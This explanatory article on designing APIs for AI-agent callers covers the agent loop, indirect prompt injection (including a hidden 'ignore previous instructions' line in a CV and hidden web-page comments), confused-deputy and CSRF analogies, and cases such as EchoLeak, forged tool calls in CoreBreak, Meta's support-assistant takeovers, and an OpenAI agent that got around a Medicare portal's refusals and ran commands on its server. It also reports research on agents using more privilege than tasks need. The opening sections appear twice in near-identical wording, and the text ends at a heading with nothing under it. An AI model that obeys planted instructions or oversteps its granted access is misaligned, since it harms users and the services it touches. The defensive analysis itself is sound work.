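# Designing APIs for callers that cannot be trusted, such as AI agents reading untrusted content

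## What changes when the caller of an API is an AI agent?

An application programming interface (API) is a set of operations that one piece of software offers to others, together with the rules for requesting them. An online shop's API might include an operation that refunds an order. Another program sends a request over the network with the operation's name and its arguments (the order number and the amount), and the service behind the API carries it out and returns a result. Web pages use the same mechanism. Clicking a "Refund" button makes the browser send such a request to the shop's server.

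For every request, the service has to establish who is calling (authentication) and decide what that caller may do (authorization). A person signs in once, and the server gives their browser a session cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request to that site. A program usually sends an API key, a long secret string that a developer gets from the service and stores with the program's settings. Anyone who has either credential can generally use it.

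Most existing interfaces were designed for either a signed-in person or a script that a developer wrote and a colleague reviewed. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next. It often holds the same cookie or key as the person or script, but it arrives at its requests differently.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in and produces text but cannot open a network connection, so a surrounding program does that for it. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description in plain English and the arguments it takes. For instance, the security firm Quarkslab built a demonstration medical assistant with a single tool, "get_patient_medical_history". Quarkslab described the tool as retrieving a patient's history by ID and gave it one required argument, the ID.

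*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, breaks the process that follows into six steps. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may fetch documents from a reference database and may write out some reasoning. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and its arguments. The program executes the call, attaching any credential the service requires. It then adds the result as text to the context, the accumulated text that the model reads before producing any output. The loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a call.

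The program holds the credential, while the model supplies only the function name and arguments. The service therefore receives a genuine credential whatever led the model to make the call. Everything the model reads goes into the same context. Developers mark off its parts with separators, but Wang and colleagues point out that the model still processes the whole as one sequence, so it can treat text from a web page as an instruction from the user.

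For example, a support employee at an online shop might ask an agent to work through the morning's helpdesk tickets. Anyone who fills in the contact form can open a ticket. The agent has three tools, each a thin layer over the shop's internal API. One looks up a customer by name, email address or customer number and returns the full record. Another refunds an order, given its number and an amount. The third sends an email with any text to any address. All three use a single API key, which the shop created years ago for its own back-office scripts and which works for every customer. Normally, the agent reads that a parcel arrived broken, looks up the customer, refunds the order and emails an apology.

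### What older interfaces take for granted

Interfaces designed for people rely on the user's judgment. The shop's refund form may have no upper limit, because no employee would refund $9,000 on a $40 order. After attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argued that much real-world authorization was never written into software. It was left to the person who stood between a request and the system, and the software behind that person has no check to replace their judgment.

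People are also slow. *The Same Endpoint Now Has Three Callers* (Phoenix, 2026) is a developer's account of a product in which a browser session, an API key and an agent all use the same operation to create a post. The older code assumed the caller was a person who could read an error message and slow down, and it recorded every caller in the audit log as a user.

People see only what the screen shows them. An employee who opens customer records one at a time might get through fifty in a day. *AI Agents Security*, a blog post on adding agents to business software, says the point of an agent is that it can take in raw data, such as every invoice in a date range or a whole product catalogue, which would make a poor screen for a human. This is useful, but the old screen's layout also limited how much data a person could read, and removing the screen removes that limit.

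A reviewer can read a script and see that it makes the same calls in the same order each time, with arguments from a known place. An agent chooses its calls and their arguments only after reading its input, such as a ticket, so nobody can review them in advance. Phoenix highlights a common bug in which a service looks up a record by the ID in the request without checking that the record belongs to the caller. A well-behaved script may never trigger this bug because it takes its IDs from its own database, but an agent may invent an ID or copy one that somebody planted in the text it reads.

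Phoenix also found a check that his agent skipped. The code that enforced numeric limits was in the layer that decodes web requests, but the agent's tools bypassed that layer and called the underlying functions directly. This is one developer's account of one product, and it includes no measurements. But other teams can look for these faults in their own code without knowing how often they occur.

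Like people, models sometimes balk at something odd. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser, giving them a task that authorized access to one account while the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though the samples are small. A service that receives an ordinary key or cookie usually can't tell which model is behind it, so it can hardly rely on the model to notice such a mismatch.

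### Instructions in what the agent reads

An agent's calls depend on the text in its context, and strangers write some of that text. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate's only access to the system is the ability to send in a document.

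The idea dates from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that a model's attacker was the person typing to it. *Not what you've signed up for* showed that an attacker could place instructions where the model would later retrieve them, such as on a public web page promoted in search results or in an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. A short first instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The chat assistant in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser even followed instructions that were hidden from the user on a web page, so an agent confined to the screen may still read more than its user can see.

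Those demonstrations, on Bing's chat assistant and on test applications built with GPT-4, were qualitative and give no success rate. Their lasting contribution is the comparison between processing retrieved text and running a stranger's code, because the text can determine whether and how the application calls another API.

At the helpdesk, an attacker would open a ticket about a late parcel and add a paragraph written like an internal note. The note would say that this customer's account has been merged with another one, and tell the agent to look up the other customer and send the order history to a given address. If the agent complies, it makes two calls, a lookup and an email. Both calls are part of its normal job and carry a valid key.

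David C concludes that the impact of prompt injection on a system with tools is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. This overstates the likely harm, since many injections fail, but it seems the right assumption when deciding what to connect to an agent because it doesn't rely on the model to resist them. In the helpdesk's worst case, a stranger can read any customer record, send it anywhere and refund any order.

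### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this kind of problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a permission, called a "home files license", to write to files in its own directory.

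The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs, and none of them work. If the compiler refuses names in other directories, users lose something they need. If it refuses names in SYSX, it blocks people who have legitimate access there. The compiler's programmers also couldn't have written that check, because the directory didn't have that name yet. If it refuses the billing file by name, every other sensitive file stays unprotected, and somebody must change the compiler each time a new one appears. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote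 it, but became wrong when the staff added the license.

Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It got some authority from the user who ran it and some from the license, and it could not specify which it was using for a given file. The staff added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but they soon had applications that needed more than two, and kinds of authority that had nothing to do with files.

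He preferred a design in which the user hands over a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no such reference to give, so the trick fails without anyone checking a name.

The permission system went wrong by relying on ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if it recognizes the person walking up to it. Similarly, when a Unix program opens a file, it gives the file's name but no credential, and the system grants or refuses the request according to who is running the program.

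The helpdesk's API key works the same way. The agent's program attaches it to every call, no matter whose words led to the call, so a call can use the shop's authority with a customer number taken from a ticket. Most web APIs identify records by plain numbers like this, which anyone can write down without having any right to the record.

Quarkslab's medical assistant reproduces the fault in a few lines of code. A tester signed in as patient 1 asked for another patient's history and got it, because the function behind the tool fetched records for whatever ID the model supplied. The firm then added a sentence to the system prompt restricting the assistant to the signed-in patient, and the same request failed. Next, the tester gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study. A hidden comment in the page asked for patient 2's full history, and the assistant returned it. A check inside the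 tool that compared the requested ID with the signed-in session's ID fixed the problem. The lab used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how easily a hidden comment could override the system prompt in current models. But without the check, the function would return patient 2's records to any model that requested them.

Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy is an authorization problem with an ordinary fix. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely. I think these positions conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different cases.

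## What changes when the caller of an API is an AI agent?

An application programming interface (API) is a set of operations that one piece of software offers to others, together with the rules for requesting them. An online shop's API might include an operation that refunds an order. To use it, another program sends the shop's server a request over the network with the operation's name and its arguments (the order number and the amount). The server carries out the operation and returns a result. Web pages work the same way, so clicking a "Refund" button makes the browser send such a request.

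The service must establish who is making each request, which is called authentication, and decide what that caller may do, which is called authorization. A person signs in once, and the server gives their browser a session cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request to that site. A program usually sends an API key, a long secret string that a developer gets from the service and stores with the program's settings. Either credential generally works for anyone who presents it.

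The designers of most existing interfaces expected the caller to be either a signed-in person or a script that a developer wrote and a colleague reviewed. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action after receiving the result of the previous one. It often holds the same cookie or key as the person or script, but it arrives at its requests differently.

### The agent loop

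A language model takes in and produces text. It cannot open a network connection, so a surrounding program does that for it. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-English description and the arguments it takes. For example, the security firm Quarkslab built a demonstration medical assistant with one tool, "get_patient_medical_history". The tool was described as retrieving a patient's history by ID, and its one required argument was that ID.

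*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, divides an agent's handling of a request into six steps. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may fetch documents from a reference database, and it may write out some reasoning. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and its arguments. The program executes the call, attaching any credential the service requires. It then adds the result, as text, to the context, which is the accumulated text the model reads before producing any output. This loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a tool call.

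The program holds the credential and the model supplies only the name and the arguments, so the service receives a genuine credential no matter what led the model to make the call. Everything the model reads also goes into the same context. Developers mark off its parts with separators, but Wang and colleagues point out that the model still processes them as one sequence, so it can treat text from a web page as an instruction from the user.

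For example, a support employee at an online shop might ask an agent to work through the morning's tickets. The agent has three tools, each a thin layer over the shop's internal API. One looks up a customer by name, email address or customer number and returns the full record. Another refunds an order, given its number and an amount. The third emails any text to any address. The agent's program holds a single API key, which the shop created years ago for its back-office scripts and which works for every customer. Anyone can open a ticket by filling in the contact form. Typically, the agent reads that a parcel arrived broken, looks up the customer, refunds the order and emails an apology.

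### What older interfaces take for granted

Interfaces for people rely on the person's judgment. The shop's refund form may have no upper limit, because no employee would refund $9,000 on a $40 order. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, published after attackers had taken over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, argues that much real-world authorization was never written into software. The people handling requests decided what to allow, and the software behind them has no check to replace their judgment.

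People are also slower than agents. In *The Same Endpoint Now Has Three Callers*, Phoenix (2026) describes one of his products, where a browser session, an API key and an agent all create posts through the same operation. Web software had long assumed that the caller was a person who could read an error message and slow down, and his code recorded every caller as a user.

People see only what the screen shows them. An employee who opens customer records one at a time might get through fifty in a day. *AI Agents Security*, a blog post on adding agents to business software, says the point of an agent is that it can take in raw data, such as every invoice in a date range or a whole product catalogue, which would make a poor screen for a human. That is useful, but the old screen's layout also limited how much data a user could read, and removing the screen removes that limit.

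A script has no judgment either, but a reviewer can read it beforehand, and it makes the same calls each time it runs, with arguments from a known place. Nobody can review an agent's calls in advance, because the model chooses both the calls and their arguments after reading the ticket. Phoenix singles out a common bug in which a service looks up a record by the ID in the request and never checks whether the record belongs to the caller. A well-behaved script may never trigger this bug because it takes its IDs from its own database, but an agent may trigger it by inventing an ID or copying one that somebody planted.

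Phoenix also found that his agent bypassed one check. The code that enforced numeric limits was in the layer that decodes web requests, but the agent's tools directly called the functions beneath it. This is one developer's account of one product, with no measurements, but other teams can look for these faults in their own code without knowing how common they are.

The assumption about judgment does not always fail, because models sometimes stop when something looks odd. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. The task authorized access to one account, but the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though the number of runs was small. A service that receives an ordinary key or cookie usually cannot tell which model is calling, so its designers can hardly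 rely on the model to notice when something is wrong.

### Instructions in what the agent reads

An agent's calls depend on the text in its context, and strangers write some of that text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate's only access to the system is sending in a document.

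The idea dates from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which showed that an attacker could place instructions where a model would later retrieve them. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. An attacker can put the instructions on a public web page and promote the page in search results, or email them to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. A short first instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The chat assistant in Microsoft Edge's sidebar followed instructions hidden from the user on a web page, so even an agent that works only through the screen may read text that its user cannot see.

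Those demonstrations, on Bing's chat assistant and on test applications that ran on GPT-4, were qualitative examples. The comparison with running a stranger's code still holds, because retrieved text can determine whether and how the application calls another API.

At the helpdesk, an attacker would open a ticket about a late parcel and add a paragraph that reads like an internal note. In it, the attacker would claim that the customer has a second account under another name and tell the agent to look it up and email its order history to a given address. If the agent complies, it makes two calls, a lookup and an email. The shop deliberately gave the agent both operations, and both calls carry a valid key.

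David C concludes that the impact of prompt injection on a system with tools is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. This overstates the likely harm, since some injections fail, but it seems right as a basis for deciding what to connect to an agent because it does not depend on how the model behaves. In the helpdesk's worst case, a stranger can read any customer record, send it anywhere and refund any order.

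### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this kind of problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

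The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs do not work. If the compiler refuses names in other directories, users lose something they need. If it refuses names in SYSX, it blocks people who have legitimate access there. The programmers could not have written that check anyway, because the directory did not have that name yet. If the compiler refuses the billing file by name, every other sensitive file stays unprotected, and somebody may have to change the compiler each time a new one appears. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the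 license.

Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user who ran it and some from the license, and it couldn't specify which it was using for a given file. The staff added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but they soon had applications that needed more than two, and kinds of authority unrelated to files. Hardy came to prefer a design in which the user passes the compiler a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no such reference to pass, so the trick fails without anyone checking a file name.

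*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the kind of permission the compiler had "ambient authority", meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for the right person. A Unix program uses ambient authority when it opens a file, because it gives the file's name but doesn't choose a credential to go with it.

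The helpdesk's API key works the same way once it is inside the agent's program. The program attaches the key to every call, no matter whose words led to it. Each call therefore has the shop's authority, even though the customer number comes from a ticket, where anyone can write a number without having any right to that customer's record.

Quarkslab reproduced the fault in a medical assistant with a few lines of code. A tester signed in as patient 1 asked for another patient's history and got it, because the function behind the tool fetched whatever ID the model supplied. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt restricting the assistant to the signed-in patient, and the same request failed. Next, the tester gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study with a hidden comment requesting patient 2's full history, and the assistant returned the records. Quarkslab fixed this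 with a check inside the tool that compared the requested ID with the ID of the signed-in session. The test used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, so how easily the comment overrode the system prompt is weak evidence about current models. Without the check, though, the function would return patient 2's records whichever model supplied the ID.

Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy is an authorization problem with an ordinary fix. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of example. In the medical assistant example, the session already identifies the only patient a request should concern, so the service can compare the request with that. A helpdesk employee is allowed to open any customer's record, and the right record for a ticket depends partly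 on the ticket's contents, so the service has nothing as simple to check against.

### Cross-site request forgery

Browsers had the same problem as Hardy's compiler. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, gives the example of a customer who signs in to a bank, whose session cookie the browser stores. Later the customer visits an attacker's page. It contains an imitation of the bank's transfer form, already filled in to send 1,000 to the attacker, and a script that submits the form to the bank as soon as the page loads. If the browser attaches the customer's cookie to the request, the bank finds the cookie valid and moves the money.

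Filippo Valsorda's *Cross-Site Request Forgery* classes this as a confused deputy attack on the ambient authority of cookies. Web developers settled on tying each request to the page that sent it. In the classic defense, the server puts an unpredictable value, called a CSRF token, in every form it serves and carries out a request only if it includes the same value, which the attacker's page cannot guess. A newer defense takes less work for the developer. Since 2023, all major browsers have sent a header that shows whether a request began on the site's own pages or on another site's, so the server can reject requests from other sites.

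Neither method helps much with an agent. Valsorda notes that API traffic generally doesn't need this protection, because a request that doesn't come from a browser can't be a cross-site forgery. That reasoning holds for a script, which a stranger's web page can't trigger, but a stranger's ticket can trigger the helpdesk agent, whose requests reach the shop's API by the same exempt route. An agent that works through a browser passes the checks because, as Hossen observes, it loads the service's real form and submits it, so the request comes from the right page with the right token. By then the model's context contains both the user's words and the stranger's, and no header records which of them led to the call.

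### What the attacker controls

Claims about defences mean little unless they state what the attacker can do. Hossen's threat model for browser agents fits the helpdesk with small changes. The attacker can write text on one page that the agent reads during its task, for example by posting a review, editing a shared document or opening a ticket. The attacker knows the agent's software, the model, the layout of the service and the defence in place, but cannot alter the user's task, the agent's prompt, the model, the browser or the network. The attacker also cannot change the service or read its data, and has no session in the user's account, since an attacker with such a session would not need an injection.

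The attack succeeds when the service completes an action that the user's task did not authorize. Hossen applies this criterion to actions that give a third party access to an account. At the helpdesk, it would also cover a refund or an email. Because the criterion is based on what the service did, an agent that reports a suspicious note and then obeys it has still failed.

These lines don't cover every threat. Wang and colleagues class reference databases and training data as only partly trusted, because some attackers poison them. A user may also be the attacker, as when Quarkslab's tester typed the request for another patient's records.

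For that last case, *AI Agents Security* proposes treating the agent as an outsider with exactly the access of the user it represents, so that it can do no damage the user could not do alone. A reader replied under the post that the agent can still do damage the user *would* not do alone, such as buying gift cards for a stranger because a shared prompt contained a hidden instruction. The author answered that this is a risk to the user and no longer a risk to the system. He compared it to a caller tricking a grandmother into buying gift cards, rather than tricking the bank's teller. The reader accepted the distinction but still worried about users inside the system, such as a bank representative or someone in human resources. The helpdesk employee is one of these users, and an agent with exactly that employee's access can reach every customer the shop has.

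### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can also go beyond its task when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact's record in its context. A compliant agent uses that record, but a drifting one queries the private sales history and searches a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. Every test task in the paper can be completed within bounds, but has something useful just outside them, so an agent that crosses them does so by choice.

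*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents built on a wide range of mainstream models chose, or escalated to, tools with more privilege than the task needed. The tests ran in simulation with a few interchangeable tools per task, so the choice was easy to score but the setting was simpler than a real deployment. One way this behaviour arises, according to *FORTIS* (2026), is that the less privileged tool lacks an optional feature and the model treats the gap as permission to use the more privileged one.

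Measured rates of overreach depend on how researchers define it. *OverAct* (2026) uses a strict definition, counting anything beyond what the user's words explicitly entail, and compares the tools an agent called with the fewest that would have sufficed. By that standard, a human assistant who checks a client's history before writing to them has also overreached, though many employers would welcome the check. Access to the manager's mailbox is harder to excuse. The paper also found that an exact list of permitted tools substantially reduced the excess without lowering the task completion rate. It treats this result as an upper bound on what a defence could achieve, because someone would have to know the right list for each task in advance.

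Suppose a customer asks the helpdesk when a parcel will arrive. The agent looks up the order, finds that it is two days late, and refunds it as a gesture of goodwill. A filter for hostile text would find nothing to remove from the ticket. An API key without permission to issue refunds would have blocked this refund, as well as one requested in an attacker's ticket.

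## Which assumptions about the caller have failed in practice?

The shop's helpdesk is an invented example, but real services have failed in similar ways. In 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, and an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government server without permission. Both were real intrusions, whereas CoreBreak and EchoLeak are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated and reported to the vendors.

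### Meta's support assistant

Meta's High Touch Support tool lets people who are locked out of their Instagram accounts ask an AI assistant to email them a password reset link. The tool relied on other software to confirm that the email address belonged to the account. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta blames the incident on a bug in that software, which did not properly compare the address a person gave with the one on the account.

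Attackers named an account, gave an address of their own and received a password-reset link. After setting a new password, they could log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the assistant added the attacker's address to the account, while Meta wrote in its letter only that the system sent the link to that address. In either version, a working check of the attacker's address against the one on the account would have stopped the attack.

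Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. Meta counted accounts without two-factor authentication whose passwords had been reset through the tool and which an outsider had probably entered. The figure is an upper limit because Meta says some of those logins may have been the owners'. Attackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the Obama White House account and the account of a senior US Space Force member. Criminals reportedly sold other high-profile accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*.

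According to the Maine entry, the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. Krebs on Security reports that instructions began to spread on Telegram that same day. Stack Overflow argues that closer monitoring could have ended the attack much sooner, because the same sensitive action kept recurring across unrelated accounts. Meta had advertised similar monitoring. In a March announcement quoted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*, the company said its AI could prevent a takeover by noticing a login from a new place followed by a changed password and an edited profile.

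Meta switched the tool off the day it discovered the attack. It also cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users pass a security check and choose new passwords. The company promised to repair the comparison before relaunching the tool, and Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, says the company has fixed the bug.

Meta insists in its letter that the support tool itself worked as intended. Stack Overflow accepts this but puts more weight on the lack of human judgment. Both can be right, because the written check failed and no support worker was there to catch the failure. A support worker might have missed it too, since attackers also fool human staff.

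Stack Overflow's proposed repair would not work here as written. Its sample code changes the recovery address only for a session signed in as the account's owner, which a locked-out person does not have. A recovery tool has to check the request against something the service stored earlier, which is why Meta's repair concerns the address on file. The attackers typed their requests directly to the assistant, so the case involved no indirect prompt injection, and filtering retrieved documents would not have stopped them.

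### CoreBreak

In Meta's case the assistant handled the request, but Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of a company called Stealth, found ways to make an agent's tools run without the model producing a call. They presented the findings, under the name CoreBreak, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The flaws were in software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel that runs the agent loop for developers. All of it treated data in the form of a tool call, or of an approval for one, as genuine.

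AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes the simplest case. A signed-in user of AWS's hosted agent service could send a conversation whose last message already contained a tool call, and the agent loop ran the named tool without checking who had written the call. AWS now rejects such messages before they reach the loop. Customers had nothing to install because AWS runs the service.

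Suppose the helpdesk ran on this service, and the shop's system prompt told the agent never to refund more than $100. An employee who could send messages to the service could have supplied a refund call for $9,000, and the limit would not have been applied because the model would not have run. AWS says the flaw exposed only the tools configured for each agent, so the employee could not have reached any others. A $100 limit inside the refund operation itself would still have blocked the refund.

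The Hacker News (2026) reported that a similar shortcut was still in Strands, AWS's open-source code for building agents, on 5 August. The shortcut is deliberate, since a comment in the code says that the loop skips the model if the latest message contains a tool call. A contributor proposed removing it in April, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. AWS instead added a documentation page telling developers to build the message history from their own application and never from input that a caller can shape. Applications that follow this advice are safe from the shortcut, but any that accept a structured history from their users may still be exposed.

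Google's Agent Development Kit lets a developer mark a tool as sensitive, so that calls to it wait until a person confirms them. An attacker who could insert events into the agent's session history could forge that confirmation. The software did not check that the tool belonged to that agent, that it needed confirmation, or that its name and arguments matched the call originally recorded. Google added these checks in version 2.5.0, released in July. That release also fixed a flaw in an optional mode for resuming interrupted work, in which the software could run a tool call that appeared in a user's message.

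Exploiting Vercel's flaw required more access. Its software runs coding agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, but lets them request certain operations outside it, such as looking up a secret or deploying a program. It trusted any process whose command line contained the file path of an approved helper program. Hostile code already in the sandbox, perhaps from a software package the agent had installed, could include that path in its own command line and request the same operations. Vercel now requires a short-lived, single-use authorization for the exact tool and input the model requested.

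These repairs verify that a tool call came from the model, or that a confirmation belongs to a recorded call. They do little against planted instructions, because a model that obeys an instruction planted in a ticket still produces a genuine call. A rule enforced by the tool itself, such as a refund limit, covers both forgery and planted instructions.

CoreBreak is publicly known only as a set of demonstrations. The Hacker News found nothing in the advisories about whether anyone had used the flaws against a live system before they were fixed. Ingber and Ivgi gave the vendors working examples but did not publish them.

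### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, did depend on a planted instruction. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers an employee's questions using the email, files and chats the employee can read. An outsider could obtain some of that material by sending the employee a single email, even if the employee never opened it.

When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the outsider's email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions. Its answer would then include an image whose web address contained text from the documents. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, and the request sent that text to the outsider.

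Each step was permitted. Copilot was supposed to read incoming mail and internal files, and its answers could include images. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would forward the request to an outside address. The design relied on the assumption that steps acceptable separately would be acceptable together. Nothing checked whether an outsider's email had determined where internal data would go.

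Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration. The helpdesk agent's lookup and email tools have a simpler version of the same weakness, and limits on single operations do not stop the agent from using the two together.

### Injections on public web pages

Demonstrations like EchoLeak show that an attack can work, but not how often anyone tries it. In a study published in April 2026, Google looked for attempts on the public web by searching Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages. The archive covers blogs, forums and comments but leaves out most social media, because it skips pages that require a login or disallow crawling.

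Google first searched for common phrases from known injections. Most matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged in the surrounding page, and people reviewed the results.

Much of what remained had a purpose other than theft. Some site owners hid joke instructions telling assistants to change their tone, while others wanted assistants to recommend their business or add context to a summary. Some tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Google classed injections as malicious if they were meant to steal data or damage the reader's machine, for instance by deleting files. It found only a small number aimed at theft, and many of the malicious examples looked like experiments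 or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google interprets this as growing interest among attackers, but it gives no counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. If the snapshots range from two to three billion pages, their size also varies by more than 32%, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for this.

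The study also measured only attempts and did not test whether any agent obeyed them. An operator whose agent reads the open web can conclude that it will sometimes encounter planted instructions, most of them crude. The figures are of little use for judging the risk to the helpdesk, because an attacker targeting a particular company would send an email or open a ticket, and neither would appear in a public archive.

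### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent broke into a server of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance programme, Medicare, without anyone needing to plant malicious instructions in the content it read. The server hosted a public portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics. Its design assumed that callers would request reports and accept a refusal.

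In June 2026, OpenAI gave the agent a question about public spending on medicine, in what ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes as an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, says this agent lacked the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body, and then turned to the Medicare portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the portal had clearly refused the agent, which found a way around the refusals.

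OpenAI's email to Services Australia explains in general terms how the agent did so. The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, with no account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The portal therefore failed to keep the contents of a request separate from commands to the server, a kind of fault much older than language models. The portal was a legacy system, and a human intruder could presumably have used the same fault.

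Nothing in the available accounts suggests that an injection played a part. OpenAI said, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), that its models were trying to look up answers and took actions the company did not intend. Albanese likewise described an agent that would not accept a refusal. Neither account explicitly rules out planted text, but the events can be explained without it. The case is best classed as overreach, more serious than the unnecessary lookups that researchers have measured in simulations.

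The known damage from the intrusion is small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The government, whose own systems had not detected the intrusion, was angrier about how long OpenAI took to report it. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August, while reviewing past agent runs, but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. It sent the message to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next day.

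After reading the email, Services Australia began repairing and hardening the system. The responsible minister asked for the data to move to the government's newer open-data site, and the government set up a taskforce to review how it handles incidents involving AI. Narrowing the agent's permissions at the portal would not have helped, because the agent used no credential there. Only OpenAI's controls on what the agent could reach, or the portal's handling of requests, could have stopped it.

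The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, cites an ABC News report about a smaller Australian case, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo the change. The agency does not identify the missing check, but the booking system carried out both changes, so any rules it had about booking times and other people's places did not stop this caller.

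The four main cases compare as follows.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's support assistant | Other software had confirmed that the email address belonged to the account | Comparing the address given with the address on file |
| CoreBreak | Data in the form of a tool call or an approval was genuine | Verifying where the call or approval came from, and that it matched the recorded request |
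| EchoLeak | Steps that were each permitted were safe together | Checking whether an outsider's text had determined where internal data went |
| Medicare portal | Callers would request only reports and accept a refusal | Keeping the contents of a public request separate from commands to the server |

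## Can the model itself tell the user's commands from instructions in what it reads?

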